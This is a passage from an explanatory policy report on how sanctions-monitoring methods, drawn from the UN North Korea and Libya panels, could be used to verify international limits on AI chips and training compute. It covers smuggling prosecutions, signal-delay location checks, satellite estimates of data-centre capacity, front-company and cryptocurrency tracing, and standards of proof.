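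Court cases are more specific, though they cover only the smugglers whom investigators found. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case over at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The chips included the H200, Nvidia's second most advanced at the time. President Trump announced plans to allow H200 sales to China on the same day that the department announced the case, according to Reuters' *senator calls for nvidia ceo to testify* (2025). An investigator tracing an H200 would therefore need the date of each sale as well as the buyers' names.

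A much larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three men with ties to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis identify them as a co-founder who sat on the board, a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor. The servers allegedly went from the United States through Taiwan to a company in Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm put them into unmarked boxes and sent them to China. CFO Dive values the servers in the scheme at about $2.5 billion over 2024 and 2025. If a server with eight chips cost $300,000, that sum would buy about 8,300 servers, containing about 67,000 chips.

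The defendants allegedly set up thousands of non-working dummy servers for inspections. They used a hair dryer to loosen the labels and serial-number stickers on the real machines and moved them to the dummies, partly to pass a US Commerce Department check. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* adds that surveillance cameras filmed some of this. An inspector who compared the stickers with the sales records would have concluded that every server was present.

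Super Micro is not a defendant. Its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty, and The Next Web (2026) reported in June that his trial was due in November. It also reported that in May Taiwan began its first criminal prosecution for AI chip smuggling, with raids on 12 locations.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that smugglers were getting the company's most advanced chips into China. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that, after the Super Micro charges, two senators asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether his remarks had influenced its decision to license some sales to China. Huang changed his position at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, saying he believed that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. According to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*,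 he said the problem arose further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers. He said that the final users were "not my customers" and were hard to identify.

Huang's testimony about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, shows how much a supplier can know about a buyer. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and at the time of the hearing was still learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from news reports.

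Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Chips in the wrong country do not prove that Nvidia broke the law, just as the missile parts do not prove that their makers did. But an agreement could reasonably require more of Nvidia than of a firm whose converters cost a few dollars each, because Nvidia sells very expensive products to a fairly small number of buyers, knew about the Megaspeed investigation, and can ask to see the goods.

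### Locating a chip by signal delay

A monitor can check roughly where a chip is without visiting it, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the number. The signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Hainan, the nearest part of China apart from some disputed islets, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

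Because the number is random, the owner cannot prepare a response in advance, and the signature prevents another computer from responding in the chip's place. But if smugglers copied the key out of the chip, they could leave a cheap computer at the declared address to respond for it.

Real distances are usually shorter than the limit. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so 10 milliseconds corresponds to about 1,000 kilometres of cable, and cables rarely run straight. Network equipment and the chip's calculation also take some of the time. A cautious monitor would still use 1,500 kilometres, because some radio links carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum.

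The owner of a chip can only add delay, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one proves very little. If the reply took 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, a range that includes Hong Kong and much of southern China. It might be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore on a congested network. Monitors could narrow this down with servers in several cities, since the chip has to be within range of all of them. Near a border they would need very fast replies. The Chinese mainland is less than 200 kilometres from Taipei, so a server in Taipei could rule out the mainland only if the reply came in little more than a millisecond.

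*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) compares signal-delay checks with in-person and video inspections. Delay checks are fairly cheap and work almost in real time, but they reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Site visits are effective but expensive. A data centre's owner could stage a video tour or fake one with AI. Avellar suggests using delay checks first and sending an inspector when something looks wrong. That seems sensible, especially as the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has a small budget and outdated technology.

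None of these methods shows what a chip is used for, and a chip could pass a location check while developers in another country use it remotely. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate committee, opened the December hearing by citing reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

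### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already offers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that reportedly estimates a chip's location from signal delay. When the company announced it in December 2025, it would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026, three days before the hearing, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The tool then covered over 100,000 data-centre chips, a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold. The company also promised to keep checking products at customers' sites after delivery. Huang told the senators that some customers and countries might not accept the tool.

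The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking for exported chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia's decision to require its own tool makes Foster's account easier to believe.

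The Chip Security Act may not lead to delay checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. The department could choose from several kinds, including location signals and "periodic" inspections. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can hide the evidence beforehand, and says nuclear inspectors give short notice for this reason. The Super Micro allegations support this objection, since setting up thousands of dummy servers takes time.

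None of this was law in early December 2026. On 3 December, Scott agreed to attach three chip bills, apparently including this one, to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explains that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law, but the final text had not appeared.

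### Starting from the factory

Weapons investigators have a major advantage over anyone looking for smuggled chips, because the people who use a weapon often leave it behind. The parts of the Kharkiv missile were in a Ukrainian city, held by a government that wanted to publicize them. A smuggled AI chip sits in a guarded building whose owner wants to keep the chip secret, and it is most valuable while it stays there.

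Chip monitors would have the advantage in tracing parts back to their makers, because few companies make AI chips. The marks in that one missile led to 26 companies, most of which presumably sell huge numbers of cheap parts to many kinds of customers. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues against building superhuman AI, has published a draft treaty with notes on the chip supply chain. According to the notes, two or three companies dominate the market for specialised memory, and perhaps only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process behind most AI chips. The notes propose monitoring memory and processor production first, and then packaging, testing and server assembly.

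Because so few factories make AI chips, monitors could work in the opposite direction from an arms investigator, who starts with a seized weapon. They could start with a complete list of the chips made and ask each owner to show that its chips were still in place. They could then learn that a chip was missing in Malaysia without finding the smuggled chip in China.

Inspectors would not need to test every chip. Suppose a data centre has declared 10,000 chips but has secretly sold 1,000 of them. If an inspector picks 50 chips at random from the registry and asks each to sign a message, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is about 99.5% (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). If the owner has sold only 100 chips, the chance falls to about 40%, and the inspector would have to test about 300 to reach 95%. Moving stickers between chips would not help the owner, because the chips themselves sign the messages.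 The inspector should run the test from inside the building, where a genuine reply arrives faster than one from a chip in another country could.

This depends on the owner letting the inspector in. In a country outside the agreement, monitors would have to rely on the methods of a sanctions panel, looking for serial numbers in customs seizures, photographs from employees and advertisements for second-hand servers. Repair requests might also help. Huang has argued that smuggled systems would be hard to keep running because Nvidia would refuse to support them, and if a request included a serial number, Nvidia could identify which customer had lost the server. But if the Super Micro allegations are true, buyers were willing to spend heavily without any promise of repairs.

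An international registry would also need to be acceptable to both China and the United States. China is unlikely to trust location checks that an American company runs from its own servers, so the agreement's members would have to operate the servers and the registry jointly. Nvidia's records cover only Nvidia's chips. Huawei and other Chinese companies also design AI chips, many of which never cross a border, and the registry would not include these unless China let monitors count them at the factory. The United States would also have to let monitors count the chips that American companies buy for domestic use, which its export controls do not track.

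## Satellite images and ship tracking in the North Korea investigations

Some governments would never let monitors count chips at a factory, so monitors would have to watch from a distance. The North Korea panel tracked ships this way. By 2018 North Korea was importing fuel and exporting coal by moving cargo between ships in open water, far from customs officers.

### Following a ship

Larger ships carry an AIS (Automatic Identification System) transmitter, which broadcasts their identity, position and course. Safety rules require crews to keep it on, and commercial firms collect the signals and sell the records. An investigator can start by looking for gaps in these records. In April 2018, the Russian tanker Patriot met another tanker while both transmitters appeared to be off. When the Patriot's signal came back later that day, it showed a change in draught (the depth of the hull below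 the waterline), which indicated that the ship had unloaded something. An image taken during the gap showed the two ships side by side, and a second image showed the other tanker at a North Korean port five days later.

The panel then had to establish who was responsible. A ship's IMO number, issued under a scheme of the UN's shipping agency, is meant to stay with the hull when the name, flag or owner changes. The panel used it to look up the owner (often a shell company), the manager, the flag state and the insurer, and wrote to them. In 2018 it also asked flag states and insurers linked to suspect ships whether they watched AIS signals. None of those that replied did, according to the panel's March 2019 report to the UN Security Council, although the data were on sale and these organisations could have deregistered a ship or cancelled its cover.

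Monitoring ships' tracking signals would not always have been enough to catch evasion. The committee put the tanker Yuk Tung on its sanctions list in March 2018. By late May the ship was broadcasting the IMO number of its identical sister ship, the Hika, which was anchored more than 7,000 miles away off West Africa. The crew painted on a false name and obtained a false registration certificate. On 28 October the Yuk Tung took on about 57,600 barrels of fuel worth $5.7 million, and no bank, insurer or tracking service raised an alert. The real Hika had by then been in a Bangladeshi scrapyard for nearly three weeks, so a check of scrapping records would have exposed the fraud. A government tipped off the panel about the transfer in November.

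### The Wise Honest

Satellite imagery showed the Wise Honest, one of North Korea's largest bulk carriers, loading coal at the port of Nampo on 11 March 2018. It then sailed for Indonesia with its transmitter off. Indonesia's navy detained it in early April after a tip, as Whalen reported in *Kim Jong Un has a fleet of ghost ships* (2019).

The panel became involved afterwards. A government it did not name supplied images of the ship at Nampo and at the Indonesian port of Balikpapan, and the panel wrote to Indonesia in June and August. Indonesia replied in September that the ship had registration papers from both Sierra Leone and North Korea. The ship carried about 26,000 tonnes of coal, with a contract value of $2.99 million.

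Much of the paperwork was false. The contract named a Hong Kong dealer in cigarette machinery as the seller, but the firm told the panel it had no idea why its seal was on the document. The supposed South Korean buyer said it had imported nothing. The panel traced the arrangements to an Indonesian trader who met regularly with North Korean diplomats in Jakarta. A North Korean banker had arranged for the trader to receive $760,000 for having the coal moved to another ship.

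Indonesia fined the captain about $28,500 and deported the crew. In November 2018 an Indonesian court released the coal to a second broker, who had helped to arrange the original deal. The panel kept tracking the coal and described what happened in its August 2019 report to the UN Security Council. The broker's company labelled the coal as Indonesian and shipped it to Malaysia in April 2019, but Malaysia refused the ship entry. Vietnamese customs officers stopped the ship in June. The panel had published its account of the case in March, which may have helped stop the shipment.

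The United States eventually seized the ship. Prosecutors in New York obtained a sealed warrant in July 2018, according to Courthouse News, and made their forfeiture claim public in May 2019. The claim relied on payments for the ship's maintenance and equipment that had passed through American banks, which did not know what they were for. The US Department of Justice called it the first seizure of a North Korean cargo ship for breaking sanctions. A judge ordered the forfeiture that October, and FreightWaves' *US to sell North Korean ship, pay proceeds to torture victims' families* reported that the government would share the proceeds of a sale with the families of two victims. OpenSanctions, a public database, lists the ship as scrapped in November 2019.

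A navy caught the ship, and an American court could take it because somebody had paid in dollars. The panel published a record of how the deal worked and kept track of the coal after a court had released it. It also asked the sanctions committee to list the captain and two companies behind the ship. The committee probably did nothing. Eric Penton-Voak, the panel's former coordinator, writes in 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024) that the committee had acted on none of the panel's recommendations on implementing sanctions since 2017.

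### Estimating oil from tanker visits

To estimate how much refined fuel North Korea was importing in total, the United States counted 89 tanker visits to North Korean ports between 1 January and 30 May 2018. It listed each tanker's deadweight, the total weight the ship can carry. The combined deadweight was about 197,000 tonnes. Because the United States did not know how full the tankers were, it calculated three totals based on different fill levels, converting tonnes to barrels at 7.7 barrels per tonne.

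| Assumed load | Fuel delivered (tonnes) | Fuel delivered (barrels) | Share of the 500,000-barrel yearly cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of deadweight | 65,783 | 506,529 | 101% |
| Half | 98,675 | 759,794 | 152% |
| 90% | 177,614 | 1,367,629 | 274% |

The total varied by a factor of 2.7 depending on the assumed loads. The lowest estimate exceeded the cap by barely 1%. At 7.5 barrels to the tonne, a rough figure for diesel, it would have been about 493,000 barrels, just under the cap. Legal sales also counted towards the cap and would probably have made up the difference.

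One-third was meant to be a cautious figure, the smallest load likely to make a voyage worthwhile. The Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, thought crews probably avoided filling their tanks completely, because pumping fuel between ships at sea is dangerous. But the panel found tankers meeting several suppliers before returning home, apparently to get a fuller load. The actual figure for 2018 was probably between the two extremes.

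Russia called the American information "fragmentary" in September 2018 and said the panel should investigate fully before the committee stopped all sales. In June 2019 China asked for more evidence. Both had reason to question the 2018 figures, and the panel itself wrote that it lacked definitive evidence of a breach. But it noticed that fuel prices inside North Korea were stable in 2019, which suggested there was no shortage.

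The objection was much weaker by 2020. The Korea Economic Institute's *North Korean Sanctions Evasion* puts that year's undeclared deliveries at about 1.7 million barrels if the tankers were one-third full and 4.6 million if they were 90% full. The lower figure looks too high, because the 146,000 tonnes it started from would be about 1.1 million barrels at the American conversion rate. Even at 1.1 million barrels, the tankers would have had to arrive less than one-sixth full, rather than one-third, to keep the total under the cap. China and Russia still objected that such figures rested on "assumptions and estimations", according to the panel's August 2020 report to the UN Security Council. They did, but no plausible assumption would have brought the total under the cap. The committee never declared the cap reached, partly because its members disagreed about how to convert tonnes to barrels,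 as German Practice in International Law's *Germany accuses Russia and China of obstructing the implementation of Security Council* explains.

### Evidence that others could check

Commercial satellite images let the eight-member panel publish evidence without the risk of revealing what a government's spy satellites can see. In February 2019 the tanker Viet Tin 01 left Singapore with about 5,100 barrels of fuel and papers for Ulsan in South Korea. Its AIS signal first listed Nampo in North Korea as the next port, then an hour later listed Kaohsiung in Taiwan. The panel published an image from Planet Labs, an American satellite company, showing a ship of similar size at Nampo's oil dock on 26 February. It printed the date and the dock's coordinates beside the image so that readers could look for other images of the same place.

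The panel could not do this for every case. It credited most of the images of transfers in its 2019 reports to an unnamed "Member State", so readers had to trust that government and the panel's checks.

A genuine satellite image can also fail to identify a ship. When the panel asked about suspected North Korean coal at the Chinese port of Qisha, China answered that most bulk carriers look alike and that it was "imprudent" to match them by satellite image alone. That criticism is fair when images are the only evidence, but it is weaker for the Viet Tin 01, where the image agreed with the signal and the false destination.

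The panel's reports had some effect even when the committee did nothing. Penton-Voak says banks and insurers were eager to act on the ship names and account details in them. But he describes the panel's computer systems as too old for basic analysis, and says any successor would need good imagery and software, which are expensive.

### Finding data centres from above

China also complained that the panel's coal images arrived too late for anyone to inspect the ships. Data centres leave more time for inspection because they don't move, and they typically take 18 to 30 months to build, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Large ones also have rows of cooling units, backup generators and usually an electrical substation, which help analysts tell them from warehouses.

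Researchers already use these features to estimate capacity. Epoch AI, a research organisation, covers 96 AI data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, so analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans and work out how much heat the units can remove. They allow for heat from other equipment to get the power available for computing, then divide by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit.

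Most estimates are less exact. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be half or double the estimate. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with another figure, they fell between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so the model may do worse on new sites. Epoch AI expects an estimate of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

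If an agreement capped each site at 100 megawatts, an estimate of 120 would mean a likely range of about 86 to 168, so the site might well be legal. An estimate of 200 would mean a range of about 143 to 280, entirely over the limit. As with the tankers, the method could establish only large breaches.

Analysts can also misread what they see. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's team mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

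Images are especially useful for checking a company's claims about its own site. Khazna, an Emirati data-centre firm, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the frame did not seem close to completion until August, though the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". In Memphis, Tennessee, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. The Federation of American Scientists says the site had permits for 15. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines.

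### What the images leave out

Ordinary satellite images don't show which chips are inside a building. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from the owner's recent purchases and the building's opening date. The chip type can matter more than the power estimate. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site's power for computing will grow by two-thirds, from 237 to 395 megawatts, by late 2028, while its computing capacity grows about four and a half times because newer chips do more with each watt. Monitors who assumed the site still used the old chips would badly underestimate its computing capacity.

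The same page lists Google DeepMind as the building's user but marks this as "speculative". Companies often keep rental deals secret, and one building may serve several customers. The images also cannot show whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. Thermal cameras may help show whether a site is running. The British company SatVu launched a heat-sensing satellite in March 2026 that can pick out details 3.5 metres across.

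Many sites are missing from Epoch AI's list, which it estimates covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, where analysts can often check images against public permits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that a government could hide a data centre by putting it underground or pumping its heat into a large body of water. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips, yet have no obvious fans outside.

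Small sites are probably the more serious gap. The Federation of American Scientists limits its method mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones can fit inside ordinary commercial buildings. But 10,000 chips, which need only about 14 megawatts, could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in under twelve days. Monitors would have to find a site that small through chip sales, electricity records or someone who worked there.

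## Following money: front companies and cyber theft

Chip sales records would give monitors the name of a buyer, but that buyer might be a front company, a firm that hides who is buying, selling or paying. The North Korea panel spent years working out who was behind such firms. Later it also had to trace stolen cryptocurrency, whose public transaction records contain no names.

### How one company leads to another

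An investigator often starts with a firm already known to work for a sanctioned state and looks for others that share its address, directors, phone numbers or bank accounts. The UN Panel of Experts (2017) compared such details when it investigated a shipment of Scud missile parts to Egypt. The buyer named in the contract was not in Egypt's company register, but its address and fax numbers matched those of Arab International Optronics, whose majority shareholder is part of Egypt's defence ministry. Egypt replied that companies with similar names are not necessarily the same company, which is true but does not explain the matching address and fax numbers.

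Sharing one detail with a known front is weak evidence, because a registration agent may register hundreds of unrelated firms at one address. Suppose that one exporter in 1,000 is a North Korean front, that half of all fronts share an address with a known front, and that 2% of honest firms do so by chance. Among 100,000 exporters, 50 fronts and about 2,000 honest firms would match, so only 2.4% of the matches would be fronts. Requiring a second match of the same strength would raise that figure to about 38%, and a third would raise it to about 94%. These figures hold only if the clues are independent. A shared phone number adds almost no evidence if it belongs to the same registration agent as the address.

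Sanctions lists are a poor guide to front companies, because fronts are set up to use names that are not listed. The panel once asked Russia about a Russian firm that part-owned a Chinese company helping to run a North Korean bank. Russia declined to investigate because the panel's letter did not mention anyone on the sanctions list.

### The Glocom case

In 2016 a government stopped an air shipment of military radio equipment on its way to Eritrea. The manufacturer, Glocom, presented itself as a Malaysian company that operated in more than ten countries and had exhibited at arms fairs. The panel found that some rucksacks in the shipment were stiffened with cigarette packaging labelled "made in DPR Korea".

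Glocom was not registered in Malaysia and had no presence at its listed address. Two Malaysian companies acted for it. International Golden Services was the contact on its website, and International Global Systems had registered the site.

The panel concluded that Glocom was a front for Pan Systems Pyongyang, which was run by North Korea's main intelligence agency, the Reconnaissance General Bureau. An invoice to one of Glocom's suppliers gave Pan Systems Pyongyang's address. Glocom's stamp included the letters "NKPY-PAN", and Korean characters in its catalogue had been blurred or blacked out. Glocom's director was a North Korean who also worked for Pan Systems Pyongyang.

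The bank records were probably the best evidence. Ryang Su Nyo, the head of Pan Systems Pyongyang, had opened accounts at a North Korean bank in the names of both Pan Systems and International Global Systems, and used both to move money in and out of the country. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for these accounts, though there might be one for a badly edited catalogue. Pan Systems Pyongyang also received money from KOMID, the sanctioned arms dealer, between 2011 and 2015.

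The network paid more than 20 suppliers and transport firms, mostly in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Many of the suppliers sold ordinary electronics and would have had little reason to suspect a weapons deal. Glocom charged about $8,000 for one model of radio, with accessories, and the five electronic cards inside it were worth about $15 in total.

Pan Systems Pyongyang began as the unofficial office of a real company in Singapore. That company's director claimed to have known nothing of Ryang's activities for ten years, but the panel found that Ryang made eight trips to Singapore from 2010 to 2016 and met the director there. The director also recalled meeting the network's representative in Malaysia once or twice at most, but the panel had information that the director had made sure the representative would attend the company's annual staff dinner. The company said it broke with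 Pyongyang in 2010, according to Arab News' *N.Korea spy agency runs arms operation out of Malaysia, UN says*, or in 2007, according to Defense News' *Sanctioned North Korean arms makers find new cover in Russia's shadow* (2025).

Malaysia had an early warning in February 2014, when its police arrested Ryang and two others on suspicion of trying to smuggle $450,000 in cash out of the country. The three said the money belonged to North Korea's embassy. The panel later asked Malaysia whether it would expel the network's representative and freeze the two companies' assets, but had received no answer when it published its report. 38 North's *A Familiar Story* (2017) welcomed the panel's new practice of naming the states that had not replied. Local media then reported that Malaysian police had acted, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malaysia's Front Office Role Enabling North Korean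 WMD Procurement*.

Companies registered in Hong Kong sent some of the payments in dollars, and several New York banks cleared them. A bank that only compared the names on a payment with a sanctions list would probably have found nothing wrong.

Glocom's website went down soon after the panel wrote to the Malaysian companies, but a new one without Malaysian contacts replaced it in December 2016. The UN Panel of Experts (2019) found that Glocom was still doing business around the world. In a draft of a later report seen by NK News, the panel wrote that two shipments of Glocom radios had reached Ethiopia's military, apparently in 2022.

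Company names are easy to replace, so investigators may learn more by tracing the people behind them. The majority owner of the company that sent the radios towards Eritrea was also listed as director of another Beijing firm. That firm had sent an earlier suspect cargo to Eritrea, which a state reported to the sanctions committee in 2012. Searching for his other companies then might have led investigators to the second company before it shipped the radios.

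### From bank accounts to stolen cryptocurrency

North Korea turned to stealing cryptocurrency around 2017, as sanctions tightened. The thefts fell within the panel's remit because the Reconnaissance General Bureau, which runs many of the hackers, had been on the UN list since 2016. The asset freeze on listed organisations covers cryptocurrency too.

Most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows the amount and the two addresses but not who controls them. Bank records, by contrast, are private but name the customer. Blockchain analysis firms look for signs that one person controls several addresses, and follow the money until it reaches an exchange that has checked a customer's identity.

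The panel's estimates came from several kinds of source. In August 2019 it estimated that North Korea had made up to $2 billion from attacks on banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. In 2021 it reported one government's estimate that $316 million in cryptocurrency had been stolen in 2019 and most of 2020. For 2022 it cited two estimates, $630 million by South Korea and more than $1 billion by a cybersecurity firm. In March 2024, in its last annual report, the panel said it was investigating 58 suspected attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. The panel itself seems mainly to have collected cases, compared accounts and connected the hackers to organisations on the UN list. Its computers were outdated, so it probably left most of the tracing to others.

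The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 states that has reported on North Korea since the panel ended, continued the count in *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). It found that North Korea stole at least $1.19 billion in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion from January to September 2025. More than $1.4 billion of the 2025 total came from a single theft from the exchange Bybit in February. Without that theft, the total would have been about $186 million, far below the 2024 figure. *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (O'Kane, 2026) gives a later US figure of more than $2 billion for all of 2025.

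The MSMT counted only thefts that its members could attribute to North Korea with high certainty, so its totals are minimums. The panel's $3 billion was the value of suspected attacks. Comparing the two is therefore a poor way to calculate how fast the thefts grew.

38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* calls the MSMT's work one of the most detailed accounts of North Korea's cyber operations. It praises the case studies of front companies and the evidence that some North Korean remote IT workers took part in thefts. But it finds that the MSMT describes many ways of moving money without showing how they fit together, so governments cannot easily tell which broker or payment service would be most useful to shut down. That criticism is fair. The panel's work on Glocom covered far less money but followed one network from suppliers to customers.

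### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. This was roughly twice the panel's estimate for all the suspected attacks from 2017 to 2023. Most of the money left in about 20 minutes, according to the analysis firm TRM Labs. The Korea Times' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (2026) quotes the firm as blaming TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking unit. The FBI also blamed TraderTraitor a day later.

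Companies began freezing the money within an hour and had frozen about $3 billion within days, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). After the Bybit theft, by contrast, the thieves had cashed out everything by September 2025. A panel that publishes once or twice a year could not have helped with the freezing, but it could have described the methods in advance or asked why some services let the money through. Several platforms said they were decentralised and could not block transactions.

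TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* counts thefts since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026. Its competitor Chainalysis reports a higher total, more than $13 billion, over a shorter period starting in 2021. The firms may have attributed different thefts to North Korea or valued the coins at different prices. Both have access to the same public ledgers, so public data do not guarantee agreement.

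### When outsiders cannot check the evidence

To attribute a theft to North Korea, an analyst has to show where the money went, that one group controlled the addresses, and that the group works for North Korea. Anyone can trace the money on the public blockchain, and the FBI published a list of addresses for the Binance theft.

The second step depends more on judgement. Chainalysis blamed North Korea about eight hours after the money began to leave Binance. *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒, explains that Chainalysis was more confident because the thieves had mixed the money with funds stolen earlier from the exchange Bitget, in a theft that investigators had also linked to North Korea. But Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor hands its takings to Chinese money launderers almost immediately. If so, the mixing might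 show that the two thefts had the same launderer, which is weaker evidence that they had the same thief.

Money spent before a theft can be more revealing. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* traces some of the funds used to prepare another 2026 theft to the wallet of a Chinese broker whom US prosecutors had charged in 2023 with laundering cryptocurrency stolen by North Korean hackers. A broker can have other clients, but TRM Labs also traced preparation money to an earlier TraderTraitor theft.

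The third step often relies on secret intelligence. Many of the MSMT's footnotes cite only information from a participating state, so a reader has to trust 11 governments that all support pressure on North Korea. The MSMT's totals are also not an independent check on the work of Chainalysis or Google's security firm Mandiant, because both firms helped to produce them. Still, the overall case against North Korea is strong, because competing firms have reached the same conclusion about many thefts even though each would gain customers by exposing a rival's mistake.

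This kind of evidence would persuade fewer people in a dispute between the United States and China over AI. If Washington used secret bank records to accuse a Chinese developer, Beijing could reasonably ask to see them. Monitors could publish the steps that others can repeat and say how confident they are in each one. They could show the remaining evidence privately to technical staff whom both governments accept.

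### Paying for chips and renting them

The methods that exposed Glocom should work well against shell companies that buy AI chips. Monitors could look for buyers that share a director, invoices that one firm receives and another pays, and deliveries to an address with no data centre. Chips are also too expensive for some of North Korea's older methods. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, the $450,000 in cash that Malaysian police found would buy only one. A cluster of 10,000 chips (1,250 servers) would cost $375 million, and few buyers could raise that much without a bank, a lender or a large investor.

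Stolen cryptocurrency could cover such a sum. The MSMT found North Korean officials using stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows the dollar, in deals for military equipment and copper. A chip seller should therefore look closely at a new customer who offers to pay in stablecoins. Other warning signs, such as a new company with no revenue spending foreign investors' money on chips, are less useful because they also describe many honest AI start-ups. The seller should ask who owns such a buyer, but these signs are a poor reason to refuse the sale.

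Renting chips leaves a much smaller financial trail than buying them. A training run of 10²⁵ operations that used 10,000 chips for just under twelve days would take about 2.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $8.3 million, or 2% of the cost of buying the cluster. Twenty front companies could split that into bills of about $420,000 each, which would not stand out among a large cloud company's accounts.

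The cloud company is more likely than a bank to notice. Chips working on one training run normally have to exchange data constantly, and such traffic between the machines of 20 supposedly unrelated customers would look very odd. The company would have to monitor its network for these links and add up each linked group's usage. Collecting identity documents would not be enough, because North Korean IT workers have invented identities to get jobs, and 38 North notes that some teams have set up companies in the United States to receive their pay.

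Identifying who is behind a deal is often enough to prove a violation of UN sanctions on North Korea, because North Korea may not sell arms to anyone. Identifying a developer would not be enough to prove that it had broken a limit on AI training. The developer could buy chips in its own name, pay from its own account and then carry out a forbidden training run, and every invoice would be accurate. Financial records could show which developers had enough computing power to break the limit. They might also show that a developer was paying for far more computing power than its customers could be using, but a series of smaller training runs, each within the limit, could account for the same spending.

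## Reporting violations: standards of proof, right of reply and the Libya record

A panel must decide whether ambiguous evidence is strong enough to publish, and whom to name. The Libya panel's 548-page report of March 2021 finds eight states in breach of an arms embargo. It is probably best known for a short passage about a drone, which is among its least supported claims.

### How much proof a panel needs

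Panels have no binding rules of evidence. The closest substitute is a 2006 report by a Security Council working group (S/2006/997). It recommends that panels rely on verified documents and their experts' own observations, corroborate their findings, and identify their sources where they can. It also recommends that they give anyone they accuse a right of reply and explain their methods in each report. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1732 (2006)*, which passed unanimously, took note of the report's recommendations "with interest" and asked the Council's subsidiary bodies to do the same, but did not make the practices mandatory.

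The UN's legal office reportedly advises panels to have two independent, verifiable sources for each allegation. Kapoor could not establish whether panels consistently follow this advice. The sources' independence matters more than their number. Suppose each source would repeat a false story one time in five. Two unconnected sources would both do so only one time in 25, but if one source got the story from the other, the risk is still one in five.

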